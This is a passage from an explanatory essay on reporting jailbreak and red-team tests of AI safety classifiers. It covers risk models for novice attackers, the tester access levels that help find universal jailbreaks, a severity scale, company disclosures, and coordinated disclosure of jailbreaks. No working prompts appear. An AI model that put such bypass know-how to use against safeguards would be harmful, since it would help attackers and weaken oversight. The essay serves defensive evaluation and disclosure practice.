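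At one suspension per 20 flags, the 3,100 flags from the ticket filter would use up 155 accounts. If a new account takes half an hour to open, the seller needs 77.5 hours on top of the 40 that the testers spent. A search that raised fewer flags would need fewer accounts.

Clymer and colleagues then convert the testers' time into an estimate of risk. Let *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) be the chance that a novice who spends time *t* on a harmful project succeeds with help from an unprotected model. *Q* is the number of requests he makes per day, and *E*(*r*) is the total time he needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. With the safeguards in place, his chance of success *p*<sub>post</sub> satisfies

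*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice's project takes 60 requests. At three a day he would finish in 20 days, but getting the requests past the safeguards adds another 40. If half of such novices would work for 20 days but only a tenth would work for 60, the safeguards will stop most of those who would otherwise have finished.

The result depends heavily on *E*(*r*), and the testers' access affects it. If the testers found a universal jailbreak quickly by watching scores, the time they took is probably shorter than a novice would need to find it himself. But it is too long for a novice who downloads the finished jailbreak, because his *E*(*r*) is close to zero however many requests he makes. A developer should run the model once for each kind of novice. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that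 it doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to attacks on AI systems, provides standard terms for an attacker's access. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker is in between. The guide also separates black-box attacks that use scores from those that use only decisions. "Black-box" alone is therefore too vague for a test report, because it fits the ticket team that got 5% through with ordinary feedback but would also fit a team that had live scores and no documents.

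Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They recommend measuring a defence's strengths and drawbacks together. Suppose the replayed attack gets 42% of adverts past filter 3.2 and 30% past filter 3.3, but the false-alarm rate is 0.1% for filter 3.2 and 0.8% for filter 3.3. The owners have to decide whether stopping another 12% of these adverts is worth flagging seven more of every 1,000 ordinary messages.

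Anthropic said in 2026 that it had deliberately given the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model a "safety margin", so they block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin is larger than for earlier models. If Fable 5 resists attacks better than those models, part of the improvement could therefore come from blocking more requests in general, and readers need the false-alarm rate to judge how much.

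Anthropic published that explanation with a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which scores finding an attack separately from using it. The scale rates a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone who has the method can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get the method. The sum of these ratings determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

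An attack that testers found with live scores could be very easy to use but hard to discover. Under the draft, a method gets no points for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable on the day of the report, but the low rating then depends partly on secrecy. If the method leaks, the jailbreak's severity rating rises even though the attack and the classifier are unchanged. A developer could avoid surprises by publishing both the current severity level and the level that would apply after a leak.

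### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 accounts of government testing disclose more than usual about the testers' access. They are company announcements, not full test reports, so it would be unfair to expect every detail, but comparing them with the checklist shows how much readers still have to guess.

| Detail | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security claim | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |
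| Access | Itemised | Itemised |
| Use of internal feedback | Monitors' reasoning made the search more efficient | Live scores guided the search |
| Budget | May to August, without hours or queries | Not given |
| Flags | "A large number" for late attacks | Not given |
| Enforcement | Bans off | Not given |
| Version | Prototypes, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
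| Success | Universal jailbreaks, without a numerical definition | Universal jailbreaks and other bypasses, without a numerical definition |
| False-alarm rate | Not given | Not given |
| Replay without inside access | Not given | Not given |

Some of the missing figures would be easy to supply. OpenAI evidently counts testing hours, since it gives a total of more than 5,000 for three other campaigns. Both companies could also state the number of flags without helping an attacker much. The most useful addition would be to replay the testers' attacks from an ordinary account, which would show which ones an outsider could use straight away.

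The US government's own notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the work took place but refers readers to the companies' posts for the resulting improvements, so it doesn't fill these gaps.

A company may also summarise its tests in general terms. In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards for more capable models, Anthropic concludes that its real-time defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to get harmful information. It says testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it has remedies for all of them. Effort is worth measuring, but readers can use this conclusion only with figures for the time and skill required and details of what the testers could see. Anthropic also notes that a successful jailbreak can make the model's answers much worse,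 which is a good reason to grade answers on a scale instead of counting every bypass as a full success.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does better on two of the checklist's items. It states which defences the main jailbreak tests leave out and reports some results by number of attempts. The label "adaptive" in Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini is less helpful, because the attacks it describes used no feedback from the probe.

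### Keeping working attacks private

Scientists normally publish enough for others to repeat an experiment. A developer who did this with a universal jailbreak would give the jailbreak to attackers, but if the developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check the result.

Much of the conflict disappears if the developer publishes the testing method but not the attacks. The ticket filter's owners can release the checklist, the number of successes at each access level, and the instructions to testers and graders. Another team can then run the same kind of test with its own attacks to check whether teams with live scores generally do much better than teams without them, though it can't confirm that the original adverts work.

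Attackers would learn something from a summary by access level, such as the table of four teams, which shows that stealing live scores would help them more than stealing the design documents. The harm is small because most attackers could guess this, and the owners can still leave out which kind of wording succeeded.

Software security has an established compromise for disclosing the attack itself. A researcher reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the company repairs it. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, point out that AI companies' bounty programmes are more restrictive. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's requires confidentiality for all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Gleave and Barton-Cooper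 propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

Anthropic already does something like this for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

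The length of the delay should depend on how quickly the developer can make a repair and how quickly someone could do harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that allows itself a month to respond. In their example simulation, the risk exceeds the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is soon enough. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

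Waiting for a repair can also mean waiting indefinitely. Google's stated reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that they need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But if Google is right about even some jailbreaks, a rule that forbids any publication before a repair would keep the public from learning about the ones that are hardest to fix. Setting a fixed date for publishing a general description avoids this, and the full prompts can stay private for longer.

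An outside body could also help support a claim about a secret attack by posting the finished adverts from its own ordinary accounts and publishing the number that got through. It wouldn't need the filter's scores or design documents. It could check the grading too, which companies now mostly do themselves using unpublished criteria. The developer shouldn't be able to choose which results the outside body publishes, and the people doing the work shouldn't own shares in the company. Clymer and colleagues say the same about testers owning shares, because they might hold back for fear of delaying a release.

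If the verifier can't start straight away, the owners can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains the adverts, which is a short code computed from the file that doesn't reveal its contents. When the verifier receives the file, it can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the adverts. The hash doesn't prove that the attack worked, so the verifier still has to run the replay, preferably against a saved copy of filter 3.2.

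An outside body is also useful when a company doesn't respond. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the problem, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence.

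They propose a clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, inform every affected company and the relevant government bodies, and coordinate publication. The CERT Coordination Center has been such a body for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports about AI systems. The tool is at an early stage and relies on companies to engage with the reports.

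The proposed clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long they took to fix. These figures would be hard to interpret if they mixed attacks from ordinary accounts with attacks that needed live scores to find. A company that gave its testers more access would tend to have more recorded jailbreaks, and could look less safe than a competitor that gave them none. Listing the figures by access level, with a separate count of the attacks that still worked in a replay, would remove much of that disadvantage.
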